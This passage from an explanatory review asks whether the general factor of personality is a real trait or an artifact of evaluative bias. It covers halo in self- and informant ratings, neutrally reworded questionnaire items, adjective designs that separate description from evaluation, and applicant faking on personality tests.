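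Anusic and colleagues concluded from the link to self-esteem that halo is more than a habit of ticking flattering boxes, and that high scorers believe their answers. This could give defenders of the GFP some support, because a stable difference in how people regard themselves is a psychological characteristic, but it is not the one that proponents describe. A person can think highly of themselves without being hard-working, kind or good with people, and the people around them evidently do not see them as excelling in every respect.

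The halo in people's self-ratings is also about large enough to explain the correlations between trait scales in ordinary questionnaires. Schimmack's analysis on Replication Index used a 100-item questionnaire that a large online sample had completed. His model had five independent traits, a factor for evaluative bias and a factor for acquiescence. The five scales had loadings of .36 to .41 on evaluative bias (with neuroticism negative). Multiplying the loadings for each pair of scales predicts an average correlation of .15, and the observed average was .17. All the data are self-ratings, though, so only the studies with several raters justify calling the factor evaluative bias.

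Self-ratings and observers' ratings may also disagree because people know things about themselves that nobody else can see. Vazire and Mehl (2008) compared both with records of what people did and found that each predicted some kinds of behaviour better than the other did. Treating all disagreement between a person and an acquaintance as error would therefore discard some accurate information.

Wiedenroth, Connelly and colleagues (2025), in *What defines Traits, Reputations, and Identity?*, examined which questionnaire items carry this private information. They had self-ratings from two samples of 664 and 478 people, with 1,615 and 1,434 informants respectively. They divided the variance in each item into a part shared by all raters, a part unique to the self-rating and a part unique to the informants, then tested which features of an item predicted the size of each part. People and informants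 agreed most about visible behaviour, such as talking a lot, and emotions, such as often feeling blue. Self-ratings had the most unique variance on items about thoughts, such as believing oneself better than others.

That supports the idea that some of the self-only variance is knowledge. If halo is what makes raters differ, flattering and unflattering items should contain more rater-specific variance than neutral ones. But in the same study, Wiedenroth and colleagues found inconsistent effects of evaluative wording across their two samples, which they think may depend on the kinds of informants or the set of items. Halo could still be present, since a favourable opinion shared by all the raters would raise agreement on the flattering items, but the link between wording and disagreement is less clear than the theory suggests.

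Private knowledge can account for only part of the pattern. It might explain why self-ratings of different traits correlate more strongly than acquaintances' ratings can confirm. It does not explain why each informant's ratings of different traits also correlate, at .16, when the correlation across two informants rating the same person is only .04. Neither informant has access to the person's inner life. If each informant saw a different real side of the person, so that a colleague knew someone admirable in every way and a sister knew someone difficult in every way, the person would have no general level of good personality for a general factor to measure.

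If halo in self-ratings reflected a real strength that other people don't see, it should still have some visible benefit. Schimmack and Hyunji Kim tested this in 458 families, where a student and both parents rated one another's personality and well-being. Halo in a person's self-ratings was not significantly related to the well-being on which the three raters agreed. This result does not rule out benefits for outcomes other than well-being.

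### Opinions that raters share

The opposite objection is that the correlation that remains across raters may overstate the GFP. Leising and colleagues divide a rater's overall opinion into the rater's tendency to think well of everybody, the rater's particular liking for the person, and the person's likeability to nearly everyone. Adding a second rater removes the effects of the first two but not of likeability, because both raters respond to it. For example, somebody with an attractive face may seem kind to a neighbour and clever to a colleague.

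Adding more raters does not remove the effect of opinions they share. In the version of the example where agreeableness and conscientiousness are unrelated and shared opinions produce the .05 between raters, individual opinions and random error would cancel out in the average of a very large panel. The correlation between the averaged ratings of the two traits would then approach .05 / .40 = .125, and all of it would come from shared opinion. Leising and colleagues make the general point that much of the high reliability of averaged ratings can come from such attitudes.

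A second rater also does not remove overlap in meaning. Leising and colleagues give the example of a person who is often late. If one acquaintance rates them as unpunctual and another as unreliable, the two ratings agree because both describe the same lateness.

The 2013 meta-analysis tested whether the general factor is real by comparing raters who had known the person for different lengths of time. People should judge someone more accurately the longer they have known them, so a real general factor should become clearer with longer acquaintance, while one that comes from superficial impressions should fade. In the short-acquaintance samples, raters had known the person for up to three years (median six months). In the long-acquaintance samples, the median was almost 14 years. The correlation between Stability and Plasticity was .57 in the short-acquaintance samples and .24 in the long-acquaintance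 samples, and the omega hierarchical of the general factor fell from .38 to .18, while agreement on the same trait rose. In the long-acquaintance samples, the general factor was little more than neuroticism, explaining 28% of the variance in that trait and at most 3% in each of the others.

To avoid an arbitrary dividing line, the author also repeated the analysis at 21 points from 0 to 20 years, each time giving most weight to samples near that point. The correlation between the two broad traits was .54 at one year and .11 at 20 years, where it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

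This is strong evidence, though it compares different people and does not follow the same pairs over time. The people in the short-acquaintance samples were younger, with a median age of about 20, and their traits may actually be less distinct. The pattern held clearly in North America, but the author could not check it in Europe. There, agreeableness hardly correlated with conscientiousness (.05) or neuroticism (.03), so the model failed before the author could look for a general factor. Some of those correlations came from as few as six studies.

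The usual explanation, that people who hardly know someone fill the gaps with a favourable picture of the average person, does not work as it stands. If every rater gave the same favourable answers about everybody, the answers would not vary and so could not correlate with anything. The guesses must depend on something that differs from person to person. Extraversion is the obvious candidate, because new acquaintances already judge it fairly well. Suppose they also assume that outgoing people are kind, which is an example of what psychologists call an implicit personality theory. If self-ratings and acquaintances' ratings of extraversion correlate at .40, and this assumption makes acquaintances' ratings of extraversion and agreeableness correlate at .25, then self-rated extraversion will correlate at .40 × .25 = .10 with acquaintances' ratings of agreeableness, even if the acquaintances have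 never seen the people they rate do anything kind. That is twice the cross-rater correlation in the worked example.

Beer and Watson (2008) applied the same idea in *Asymmetry in Judgments of Personality*. They predicted that if raters rely on implicit theories when they lack information, traits should correlate more strongly in ratings of others than in self-ratings. They found that the average correlation among the Big Five was about .22 lower when spouses did the rating than when complete strangers did.

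Agreement between raters does not prove that they have perceived a trait, because strangers can also agree about a person they know nothing about. In *Personality judgments from everyday images of faces*, participants rated the Big Five from ordinary photographs, and the reliability of the averaged ratings ran from .76 for neuroticism to .85 for extraversion. Any two raters agree much less than the whole panel's reliability suggests (with 20 raters, an average correlation of .17 between pairs is enough for a reliability of .80), but the ratings were still far from random. Penton-Voak and colleagues (2006) found that faces that look agreeable to strangers also look somewhat more open, conscientious, extraverted and emotionally stable to them.

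One comparison suggests that shared opinion has little effect on ratings by people who know the person. If informants had a common view of someone's reputation that the person did not share, ratings of different traits should correlate clearly more between two informants than between an informant and the person. In the figures from Chang and colleagues, these correlations are .04 and .03, respectively. The comparison cannot detect any reputation that the person also believes, and likeable people presumably know that others like them.

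The best evidence that the general factor is a real trait comes from schoolchildren. Rushton, Bons and colleagues reanalysed ratings of 391 Italian pupils aged 13 and 14, made by the pupils, their teachers and their parents on a 65-item questionnaire. They found a general factor in what the three kinds of rater agreed on, with loadings of .86 for openness, .82 for agreeableness, .80 for conscientiousness, .66 for extraversion and .41 for emotional stability. It accounted for 54% of the reliable variance and 18% of the total. After the model removed each rater's influence, the Big Five correlated at .46 on average, about four times the figure in the 2013 meta-analysis.

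Rushton and colleagues think that earlier studies failed because the raters knew the adults they rated less well than teachers and parents know a teenager. But the general factor was weakest among people who had known each other longest, which is evidence against this. School is a more likely explanation. Parents, teachers and pupils all see the same marks and reports, and a pupil who does well may get credit from all three for being curious, diligent and cooperative, the three traits with the highest loadings. If so, the raters' opinions are far from independent, and the method cannot separate them from the traits. The data also cannot rule out that some children of that age really do better than others in all three traits.

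### Twins who rate themselves

Twin studies might seem to avoid this problem, because a rater's passing opinion is unlikely to be inherited. Rushton, Bons and colleagues extracted a general factor from the self-ratings of 680 pairs of Japanese twins. Identical twins' scores on it correlated at .50 and fraternal twins' at .21. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half of those that vary, so doubling the difference between the correlations gives a rough estimate of .58 for heritability, the share of variance due to genetic differences. Emotional stability loaded .62 on the factor and conscientiousness .58, but agreeableness loaded only .20.

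This evidence is flawed because each twin rated only themselves. Halo in self-ratings is stable and closely tied to self-esteem. If genes influence self-esteem, as they influence most psychological characteristics, identical twins will resemble each other in how favourably they rate themselves. A general factor that consisted entirely of halo could then be 58% heritable. The figure counts against the idea that the factor is random measurement error, but it does not show whether people inherit a tendency to be good at everything or a tendency to see themselves that way.

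Comparing an acquaintance's rating of one twin with the other twin's self-rating would distinguish the two explanations, because these ratings share neither a rater nor a self-image. But the expected correlation is tiny. If agreement between raters is .40, the true correlation between two traits is .125, and identical twins correlate at .50 on whatever causes it, then one twin's self-rated conscientiousness should correlate with an acquaintance's rating of the other twin's agreeableness at .40 × .125 × .50 = .025. A study would need about 1,600 pairs just to reduce the standard error to .025.

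McCrae and colleagues (2008) used models to test how far Stability and Plasticity, two broad factors above the Big Five, reflect real traits or bias. They reanalysed twin data from several countries and data from American studies in which other people had also rated the participants, and added new data from German twins with more than one source of ratings. Models in which only bias linked the Big Five fitted better than models in which only real broad traits did, and models with both fitted slightly better still.

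## What happens to the factor when test items are worded neutrally

Ratings by several people suggest that much of the general factor comes from the person filling in the questionnaire, but the wording of the items may determine how strongly it appears. If flattering items let people's opinions of themselves affect their scores, the general factor should shrink when researchers rewrite the items in neutral terms. Martin Bäckström, Fredrik Björklund and their colleagues at Lund University in Sweden have tested this in a series of studies. Erik Pettersson and colleagues tested it with adjectives, choosing both a flattering and an unflattering word for each end of a trait.

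### How flattering items make traits correlate

Most personality words both describe people and judge them. *Construct-irrelevant item attributes* illustrates this with four words about money, following a scheme by the psychologist Dean Peabody. "Generous" and "extravagant" both describe someone who spends a lot, but "generous" is praise and "extravagant" is criticism. "Thrifty" and "stingy" differ in the same way for someone who spends little. A typical questionnaire would ask only about "generous" and "stingy", so the answer that indicates more spending is always also the more flattering one.

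Bäckström and Björklund (2013), in *Social desirability in personality inventories*, illustrate the effect of item wording with two imaginary people, Jack Enhancer and Jill Fair, who are equally extraverted. Jill responds only to what an item describes. Jack also senses how popular the described behaviour is and rates himself higher on items that sound good. If an item has no such appeal, the two give the same rating. Jack may inflate his ratings without lying or even being aware of it.

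A tendency to enhance therefore raises ratings in the same way as a rater's overall opinion, but only on flattering items. Suppose that agreeableness and conscientiousness are unrelated, that each has a scale of ten items, and that every item loads .6 on its own trait and .35 on the tendency to enhance. An agreeableness item and a conscientiousness item then correlate at .35 × .35 = .12, which is easy to overlook. The two scale scores correlate more strongly, because adding up the items averages out the remainders but not the enhancement:

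100 × .12 ÷ (10 + 90 × (.36 + .12)) = .23

That is the average correlation in the largest meta-analysis of the Big Five. If neutral wording reduced the loading on enhancement to .10, the scales would correlate at .02.

### An item's mean rating as a guide

The Lund researchers identify flattering items by their mean rating, which they call popularity. If an item's mean is well above 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, after reverse-scoring where necessary, most people have placed themselves at the desirable end. Bäckström and Björklund tested this measure on three Big Five questionnaires, completed by 1,698, 1,388 and 878 Swedish-speaking volunteers. Across items, popularity correlated with loading on the first principal component at .50, .42 and .62, so the more popular items contributed more to whatever all the items had in common. Popular items also correlated more strongly with two scales of social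 desirability, although this relation weakened among the most popular items.

A high mean self-rating does not prove that an item is flattering, since most people may really be helpful. In *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales*, 50 Swedish students rated the items' desirability directly. Mean self-ratings correlated at .67 with these ratings, so they are a useful guide to desirability but leave more than half of its variance unexplained.

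### Rewriting the items

Evaluative neutralization means rewording an item so that neither answer is clearly more flattering, while still measuring the same trait in the same direction. The researchers reword an existing item, ask people to judge how desirable the new version is, and then give it to a different group for self-ratings. They keep items whose means are close to the midpoint and that still correlate with the rest of their scale.

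| Trait | Original item | Reworded item |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | "Like order" | "Am only pleased if things are put in systematic order" |
| Extraversion (low end) | "Avoid contact with others" | "Feel at ease even with being alone" |
| Agreeableness | "Love to help others" | "Have a need to help others" |

The group started from a single factor above the Big Five, which Bäckström (2007), in *Higher-order factors in a five-factor personality inventory*, found among 2,019 people who had taken a 100-item questionnaire online. The factor was related to social desirability in a subsample of 196. Bäckström, Björklund and Lindén (2009), in *Five-factor inventories have a major higher order factor related to social desirability*, then examined three questionnaires and attributed almost all of the variance the traits shared to one such factor. When they reworded one questionnaire neutrally,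 its items became much less desirable but still formed five factors. People low in social desirability answered the original and neutral items in much the same way, while people high in it answered them differently. The example of Jack and Jill predicts this difference. If the rewording had simply made the items worse, both groups' answers should have changed.

Bäckström and Björklund's 2013 study showed that rewording items neutrally takes no special skill. Psychology students each got a few tips, such as choosing a less flattering adjective, and had 15 minutes to reword ten items. Seventy finished, producing 700 new items, of which 288 were usable and significantly less desirable than the originals. The researchers built five eight-item scales from a random selection of the 288, and 127 people completed these along with the original items.

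The average correlation between the traits fell from .27 on the original scales to less than .10 on the new ones, and the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 27.8% to 19.8%. The new scales were less reliable, especially openness (.52, compared with .70) and agreeableness (.70, compared with .88). But random error can account for only a small part of the drop in correlation, because correcting for unreliability in both versions raises the averages to roughly .32 and .12.

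The traits were still related on the new scales, but positive and negative correlations partly cancelled out in the low average. Openness correlated at −.27 with conscientiousness and −.22 with agreeableness, while extraversion still correlated at .32 with openness and .25 with agreeableness. Ignoring the signs, the average was about .18. With 127 people, some of this is chance, but the rewording appears to have removed the consistently positive pattern that a general factor requires and left other connections between traits in place.

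Bäckström and Björklund (2016), in *Is the general factor of personality based on evaluative responding?*, found a robust general factor in a standard questionnaire and an unreliable one after they neutralized the items. When they made the neutral items evaluative again, the general factor reappeared. They argue that a factor truly above the Big Five should appear whenever a questionnaire measures those five traits, however the items are worded.

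### A full questionnaire with neutral items

The group's finished questionnaire has 120 items, with Swedish and English versions written separately. The students rated items on a scale where 5 is neutral and 9 is desirable. The neutral Swedish items averaged 5.67 and the standard ones 6.55, so the neutral items were still slightly flattering. Among the standard items, more desirable items correlated more closely with a measure of evaluative responding (*r* = .72 across items), but this relation almost vanished among the neutral items (.09).

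The researchers then tested how much adding a GFP improves the fit of a model with five uncorrelated traits. The table gives a fit index on which 1 is perfect. They counted a gain of more than .02 as substantial.

| Questionnaire | Five traits only | With a GFP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, English | .862 | .875 | .013 |
| Neutral, Swedish | .844 | .850 | .006 |
| Standard, 20 scales from the same item pool | .564 | .682 | .118 |
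| Big Five Inventory-2 | .722 | .835 | .113 |
| 50 least popular of 100 marker items | .852 | .914 | .062 |
| 50 most popular of 100 marker items | .817 | .942 | .125 |

Different people filled in most of these questionnaires, so the comparison is loose. The last two rows are more informative because the same 6,044 Swedes answered both sets of items. The gain was twice as large for the popular items. Even the less popular half showed a clear general factor, so choosing the mildest items from an existing questionnaire works less well than rewriting them.

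No model in the table fits the neutral questionnaires well, because their scales still correlate across traits to some extent. When the researchers let each scale load freely on an extra factor, the fit rose to .910 for the English version and .880 for the Swedish one. When they required all the scales to load equally, as they would if one influence affected them all, nearly all of the gain disappeared. The remaining correlations therefore connect particular scales rather than all of them. Bäckström, Björklund and colleagues (2023) came to a similar conclusion in *The NB5I*, where they found that the five traits correlated less in the neutral questionnaire than in a standard one.

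An item is neutral only for a particular population, so translators cannot assume that it stays neutral in another language or culture, where people may value the same behaviour differently.

### Items about doing things well

Questionnaire items that flatter people often do so by describing them as competent. Bäckström, Björklund and colleagues (2020), in *Five-Factor Personality Inventories Have a Competence-Related Higher-Order Factor Due to Item Phrasing*, distinguish items about how well people do something ("Get chores done right away") from items about what they tend to do or feel ("Love large parties"). Students classified about half of the items in three standard questionnaires as competence items, while the researchers classified about a third that way.

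When the researchers classified the items, the first component explained more of the variance among competence items than among the others in all three questionnaires: 28% against 17%, 26% against 20%, and 34% against 25%. The differences were smaller when students classified them. But the two sets of items covered different parts of personality. In one questionnaire, for example, the competence items came disproportionately from conscientiousness and neuroticism, which correlate with each other anyway.

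The researchers therefore paired each of 100 items with a new one on the same aspect of personality, so that one item in each pair was more about competence than the other. Two hundred people answered all the items. The first component of the five trait scores explained 45% of the variance in the competence half and 37% in the other half. Assuming the traits are equally correlated, these percentages correspond to average correlations of about .31 and .21. Competence wording thus strengthens the general factor, but a sizeable factor remains without it.

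The first components of the two halves correlated at .94, so they were nearly the same dimension. Bäckström and colleagues think that a competence factor distinct from the ordinary GFP would have supported a real trait, and that not finding one provides no such support. This inference is doubtful, because if the GFP is effectiveness in dealing with the world, as its proponents believe, items about effectiveness should measure the same factor as other items, only more strongly. Evaluative responding would produce the same result, because competence is flattering, so we cannot use the finding to choose between the two explanations.

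### Separating what a word describes from whether it is praise

A better test keeps the description the same while changing how favourable the wording is. Allen Edwards, a psychologist who studied social desirability in questionnaires, did this in the 1960s. Pettersson (2023), in *Opportunities of measuring hierarchical models of psychopathology*, describes how Edwards had people rate themselves on sets of four words such as "stingy", "thrifty", "generous" and "extravagant". Each set had a favourable and an unfavourable word for each end of a trait. The first component of the answers reflected whether the words were favourable, not which end of the trait they described. People at its low end called themselves both stingy and extravagant, both distrustful and gullible, and both domineering and submissive.

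Pettersson, Turkheimer and colleagues (2012) applied the same design to the GFP in *The General Factor of Personality and Evaluation*. They asked 619 people to respond to 120 adjectives, arranged in 30 sets of four. The set for achievement-striving was:

| | Flattering | Unflattering |
|---|---|---|
| Low striving | easy-going | unambitious |
| High striving | driven | workaholic |

Combining this set with Edwards's words about money shows how the design can separate the two explanations. If people high on a GFP really strive more and give more, every word for high striving should correlate positively with every word for free spending, whether or not the words are flattering. If evaluation produces the GFP instead, words should correlate positively when both are praise or both are criticism.

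| Pair of words | Real tendency to strive and give | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| driven, generous | positive | positive |
| driven, extravagant | positive | negative |
| workaholic, generous | positive | negative |
| workaholic, extravagant | positive | positive |

Most word pairs in an ordinary questionnaire are like "driven" and "generous", for which the two explanations predict the same correlation. The design also rules out acquiescence as the cause of the pattern, because someone who agrees with everything would accept all four words in a set, whereas an evaluative factor separates the two flattering words from the two unflattering ones.

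Pettersson and colleagues extracted six factors from the adjectives. These fitted the data well and resembled the Big Five, and a higher-order factor looked much like the GFP. But after the Schmid–Leiman transformation, which converts the hierarchy into direct loadings on each adjective, the higher-order factor grouped words that expressed the same judgement even when they described opposite behaviour. For example, "unambitious" and "workaholic" were both at the negative end.

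A disposition to act in a particular way cannot produce those loadings. If people low on the factor tended to work less than others, they should call themselves "unambitious" and reject "workaholic", and if they tended to work more, they should do the reverse. Both words are criticisms, but they do not describe a shared behaviour.

The researchers next isolated this evaluative factor with exploratory structural equation modelling, which allows every adjective to load on every factor. The remaining factors grouped "driven" and "workaholic" together as words for high striving, and correlated only weakly with one another. Pettersson and colleagues concluded that the GFP mainly reflects evaluation rather than description.

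A defender could answer that the GFP is a skill, not a tendency to do more or less of anything. Someone without it might neglect their work for weeks and then work through the night before a deadline, so opposite descriptions would both fit. Pettersson accepts that a single pair of opposites can describe a consistent style, such as being domineering towards subordinates and submissive towards superiors. But the low scorer would have to fit all the pairs at once: stingy and extravagant, inhibited and impulsive, tense and lethargic. Such a person is much harder to imagine than someone with a low opinion of themselves who accepts any criticism on the list.

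Pettersson's (2012) dissertation, *Evaluation is a Confound in Personality Measurment*, tested whether removing evaluation makes trait scores more useful. With evaluation removed, traits related more sensibly to everyday behaviour and to people's interests. His prediction that evaluation had been hiding the effects of specific genes failed, because the links between the genes and the traits amounted to less than 1% of the variance both before and after he removed it.

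### Whether neutral wording removes something real

Being kind or competent is itself desirable, so an item with no praise in it may no longer be about kindness or competence. Some of the reworded items do seem to have changed meaning. "Have a need to help others" suggests a compulsion more than warmth, and plenty of sociable people "feel at ease even with being alone". *The Non-Evaluative Circumplex of Personality Adjectives*, by Saucier, Ostendorf and Peabody, controlled for evaluation in English and German trait words and found two descriptive factors in both languages, roughly assertive versus unassertive and tight versus loose. Some of the Big Five may therefore depend partly on evaluation to be distinct from one another.

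If neutral wording had removed the trait content, the neutral scales should be unreliable or disagree with other measures of the same traits. The finished scales have reliabilities close to .90. Their correlations with other measures were less consistent in a sample of 249 students who took three English questionnaires.

| Trait | Neutral scale and Big Five Inventory-2 | Neutral scale and popular marker items | Big Five Inventory-2 and popular marker items |
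|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .45 | .55 | .88 |
| Agreeableness | .67 | .61 | .79 |
| Conscientiousness | .82 | .83 | .88 |
| Emotional stability | .88 | .88 | .90 |
| Openness | .77 | .60 | .75 |

The researchers regard these figures as strong support for the neutral scales. That is fair for conscientiousness and emotional stability. For extraversion it is not, since standard extraversion on the Big Five Inventory-2 correlated slightly more with neutral emotional stability (.50) than with neutral extraversion. Removing the evaluative factor statistically raised the agreement on extraversion only from .45 to .47, so the neutral scale must have lost or changed something other than flattery. (In a Swedish sample, the agreement was better, at .69 with the marker items, and rose to .83.)

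The rewording also left some evaluation in place. Anxiety and depression are hard to describe without making them sound undesirable, and raters still judged the reworded neuroticism items to be undesirable. In the 2013 study, the neutral emotional stability scale correlated at .66 with a scale of self-deception, compared with .58 for the original. In the later study, it correlated with all five standard traits, at .40 to .50 with extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Some of the missing general factor seems to remain in emotional stability.

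Test designers also object that questionnaires need some items that only extreme scorers accept, because these distinguish very conscientious people from fairly conscientious ones better than items with means near the midpoint do. Bäckström and Björklund reply that questionnaires can instead vary the situations and behaviours they ask about. Answers to the neutral items also vary at least as much between people as answers to standard ones, and they don't cluster near the top of the scale.

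The scales' correlations with other measures are harder to interpret. On the Big Five Inventory-2, all five traits correlated with life satisfaction, from .16 for openness to .72 for emotional stability. On the neutral scales, the correlation fell from .57 to .27 for extraversion and from .43 to .11 for agreeableness. The drop is an improvement if the standard correlations are inflated because people who describe their personalities favourably also describe their lives favourably, but a loss if kind and outgoing people really are happier. It is unclear from these data which reading is correct, because personality and life satisfaction were both self-rated.

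In *Social desirability in personality inventories*, Bäckström and Björklund (2014) measured what neutral wording removes by taking the difference between a person's scores on the evaluative and neutral items for each trait. These differences formed a general evaluative factor. Peers' ratings also contained such a factor, but it did not correlate with the one in the self-ratings. If neutral wording had removed a visible quality like kindness, acquaintances should have noticed it, and the two factors should have correlated. In *Value Neutral Items Increase the Theoretical Relevance and Practical Usefulness*, the final report on the project, Bäckström writes that people who scored high on the factor when rating themselves also tended to score high when rating others. This suggests a habit of judging both oneself and others in terms of good and bad.

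But in the same 2014 study, people who scored high on the evaluative factor received better performance ratings from their superiors, even after controlling for the Big Five. Confidence may help people do their jobs, or it may only impress managers, whose ratings are also subject to the halo effect. Either way, the flattering part of a self-description contains some information about how a person gets on at work, which neutral items alone would miss. Bäckström and Björklund suggest measuring evaluation separately instead of leaving it mixed into all five traits.

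## Deliberate faking by job applicants

Job applicants have more reason to flatter themselves than volunteers who fill in an anonymous questionnaire, because an applicant's answers may decide whether they get the job. If a wish to look good can produce a general factor, the effect should be easiest to see among applicants.

### Higher scores and higher correlations

Faking can raise everyone's scores without changing the correlations between traits. Suppose that conscientiousness and emotional stability are unrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that every applicant exaggerates both by .5. The averages rise by .5, but the correlation stays at zero because everyone has moved by the same amount. Now suppose that half the applicants exaggerate both traits by 1 and the other half answer honestly. The averages again rise by .5, but the exaggeration now differs between people. It has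 a variance of .5 × .5 = .25, which both scores share:

correlation = .25 ÷ (1 + .25) = .20

The correlation depends on how much applicants differ in faking. If 90% of them exaggerated by one standard deviation, average scores would rise by .9 standard deviations, but the correlation would be only .08.

Griffith, Chmielowski and Yoshita (2007), in *Do applicants fake?*, asked people who had applied for a job to take the same personality test again, this time answering honestly. Between 30% and 50% had scored higher as applicants, depending on how large a difference the researchers counted as real. In the example above, those proportions would produce correlations of .17 to .20.

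Applicants exaggerate some traits much more than others. In *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006), applicants scored .45 standard deviations higher than non-applicants on conscientiousness and .44 higher on emotional stability. The differences were much smaller for agreeableness (.16), openness (.13) and extraversion (.11). All of these differences were smaller than those in experiments where researchers tell people to fake.

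### The ideal-employee factor

Schmit and Ryan (1993), in *The Big-5 in Personnel-Selection*, compared students' and job applicants' answers to a standard Big Five questionnaire. A five-factor model fitted the students' answers but not the applicants'. Schmit and Ryan suggested that the applicants' answers contained an additional "ideal-employee factor", which combined items from several traits into a picture of someone hard-working, considerate, organized and self-reliant. Unlike students, applicants compare each statement with their picture of a good worker as well as their picture of themselves. An applicant who pictures a good worker as hard-working and calm, and is keen to match that picture, will raise their answers on both.

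Klehe, Kleinmann and colleagues (2012), in *Responding to personality tests in a selection context*, examined the ideal-employee factor in 149 recent or soon-to-be graduates who went through a realistic two-day selection process for a management trainee position. Adding this factor to the Big Five model improved its fit. The average loadings on the factor were .67 for conscientiousness, .53 for emotional stability, .34 for agreeableness, .21 for extraversion and .17 for openness. In the largest meta-analysis, the Big Five's loadings on the general factor follow the same order but range only from .54 to .36.

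The researchers also compared the participants' answers with norms from 11,724 people who had answered under low-stakes conditions. The more an item's average exceeded the norm, the more strongly the item loaded on the ideal-employee factor (*r* = .89 across the 60 items). This is good evidence that the factor is related to score inflation, although graduates who want to be managers may really be more conscientious than the general population. Each person's factor score also correlated .70 with their estimated inflation, but this is much weaker evidence. The researchers had no honest answers from the participants, so they estimated inflation from how far a person's answers exceeded the norms. Anyone with high scores on most traits would therefore get both a high inflation estimate and a high score on a general factor, whether or not they had faked.

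Students and applicants differ in more than their motives, so an experiment is a better test of whether motive changes the correlations. Ziegler and Buehner (2009), in *Modeling Socially Desirable Responding and Its Effects*, gave 341 psychology students a 240-item Big Five questionnaire twice, about two hours apart. Everyone answered honestly the first time. The second time, a randomly chosen control group of 167 answered honestly again. The other 174 imagined that their answers would decide whether they got a place to study psychology, and were warned that an expert would look for obvious faking.

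The students who faked raised their scores on conscientiousness and emotional stability by about 1.7 standard deviations each, but left their openness scores unchanged, presumably because they did not think raising them would help. Their trait scores also became more closely correlated. The table shows six of the ten correlations, with neuroticism reversed, and the average of all ten.

| Traits | Faking group, honest answers | Faking group, faked answers | Control group, second honest answers |
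|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness and emotional stability | .15 | .72 | .36 |
| Conscientiousness and extraversion | .04 | .33 | .10 |
| Agreeableness and openness | .17 | .34 | .22 |
| Agreeableness and extraversion | .11 | .25 | −.01 |
| Emotional stability and extraversion | .39 | .37 | .36 |
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | .17 | .16 | −.01 |
| Average of all ten | .18 | .31 | .11 |

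Motive alone can therefore enlarge a general factor. But the increase was uneven, and more than a third of it came from the two traits the students exaggerated most.

Ziegler and Buehner then fitted a model that left out openness and included a common factor for each occasion. With the common factor accounted for, the correlation between conscientiousness and emotional stability in the faking group fell from .72 to .08. They concluded that the variance the Big Five share could be bias. But the experiment also gives a reason not to extend this conclusion to honest answers. The common factors on the two occasions correlated at .78 in the control group but only .23 in the faking group. The students who described themselves most favourably when answering honestly were mostly not those who did so when faking, so whatever produced the common factor in the honest answers was largely different from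 what produced it in the faked ones.

### Real applicants whose answers have the same structure

Several studies of real applicants have found higher scores but no change in the general factor. Van der Linden, Bakker and Serlie (2011), in *The General Factor of Personality in selection and assessment samples*, found signs of socially desirable responding among people tested for selection, but the factor structure and the general factor were unaffected. *The Motivation and Opportunity for Socially Desirable Responding* (2019) compared candidates for selection with people tested for their own development (3,980 in total). Average scores differed, but the general factors were very similar. This may be partly because people in a development assessment also want to make a good impression.

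Anglim, Morse and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing Job Applicants to Non-applicants Using an Item-level Bifactor Model*, help explain why the structure can stay the same. They compared 1,613 Australian job applicants with 1,613 people who had answered for confidential research and were similar in age, with the same proportion of men and women. Both groups completed the 200-item HEXACO inventory, which measures six traits, including Honesty-Humility (sincerity, fairness, and lack of greed and pretension). The applicants scored higher on agreeableness (by 1.06 standard deviations), Honesty-Humility (.86), conscientiousness (.77) and extraversion (.73). The two groups hardly differed on openness or on emotionality, a trait that includes anxiety and sentimentality.

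These gaps came mainly from the situation. An average of 1.6 years later, 260 of the applicants and 347 of the non-applicants completed another questionnaire purely for research. In this subsample, the average gap on the four traits fell from .81 to .15.

Despite the large differences in scores, the average correlation among the six traits, ignoring sign, was .21 for non-applicants and .22 for applicants. Anglim and colleagues used a bifactor model to separate the traits from an evaluative factor, which reflects how flattering a person's answers are. Applicants scored 1.31 standard deviations higher on this factor, and allowing for it reduced the average gap on the four traits from .88 to .30. But applicants also differed less from one another on the evaluative factor. Its standard deviation was .74 times as large as among non-applicants, so its variance was about 55% as large (.74²), compared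 with 71% for the trait factors.

The researchers think the main reason is that people who normally describe themselves modestly raise their answers most, while those already close to the ideal have little room to do so. If so, faking makes applicants more alike, whereas in the earlier example it adds differences between them. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, a meta-analysis of 20 studies that tested the same people as applicants and in a low-stakes setting, also found moderately higher average scores and slightly less variation when people answered as applicants.

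Ziegler and Buehner instead suggest that studies often combine applicants for many jobs, which hides the effect because people exaggerate different traits for different jobs. Anglim and colleagues doubt that the differences between jobs are large enough to hide it. They reanalysed ratings of how desirable answers would be for a nurse, a used-car salesperson, a firefighter and a job in general. The desirability common to all four accounted for 45% of the variance, and differences between jobs for only 6%.

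Almost the same items also had the highest loadings on the general factor among applicants and non-applicants, and loadings on the first principal component correlated at .98 between the groups. Items' loadings on the evaluative factor correlated at .86 with how much a separate group of students raised their score on each item when told to fake. Anglim and colleagues conclude that an evaluative process affecting individual items may produce the GFP, in ordinary research as well as in job applications.

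However, a real common trait could produce the same pattern of loadings. If some people really are more diligent, patient and sociable than others, items about these qualities will load on the general factor, and applicants would choose to exaggerate their answers to the same items. Anglim and colleagues accept this and think that a reasonable share of the factor in low-stakes data reflects real differences.

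Conscious faking is probably rare in low-stakes data. The researchers used the follow-up sample to flag anyone whose original scores on at least two of the four traits were well above what their later answers predicted. They flagged 30.0% of applicants and 3.5% of non-applicants. The method cannot detect people who flatter themselves equally on both occasions, so habitual self-flattery could still contribute to the low-stakes factor.

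### Forced-choice tests

A test can limit faking by making respondents choose between flattering statements. In a forced-choice test, a respondent might have to choose which of "I finish what I start" and "I stay calm under pressure" describes them better. If the two statements are equally desirable, wanting to make a good impression is no help in choosing. Suppose the appeal of each statement depends on the trait it measures and on the person's tendency to enhance:

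appeal of "finish" = .6 × conscientiousness + .35 × enhancement

appeal of "calm" = .6 × emotional stability + .35 × enhancement

The person chooses the statement with the greater appeal. The difference between them is .6 × (conscientiousness − emotional stability), so enhancement cancels out.

A real general trait would cancel out too, if it raised both traits being compared equally. Someone high on all five traits and someone low on all five could make the same choices. If each chosen statement earns one point for its trait, everyone also gets the same total, and the scores show only which of a person's traits are stronger than their others. Employers usually want to know which applicant is more conscientious, and these scores cannot properly show this.

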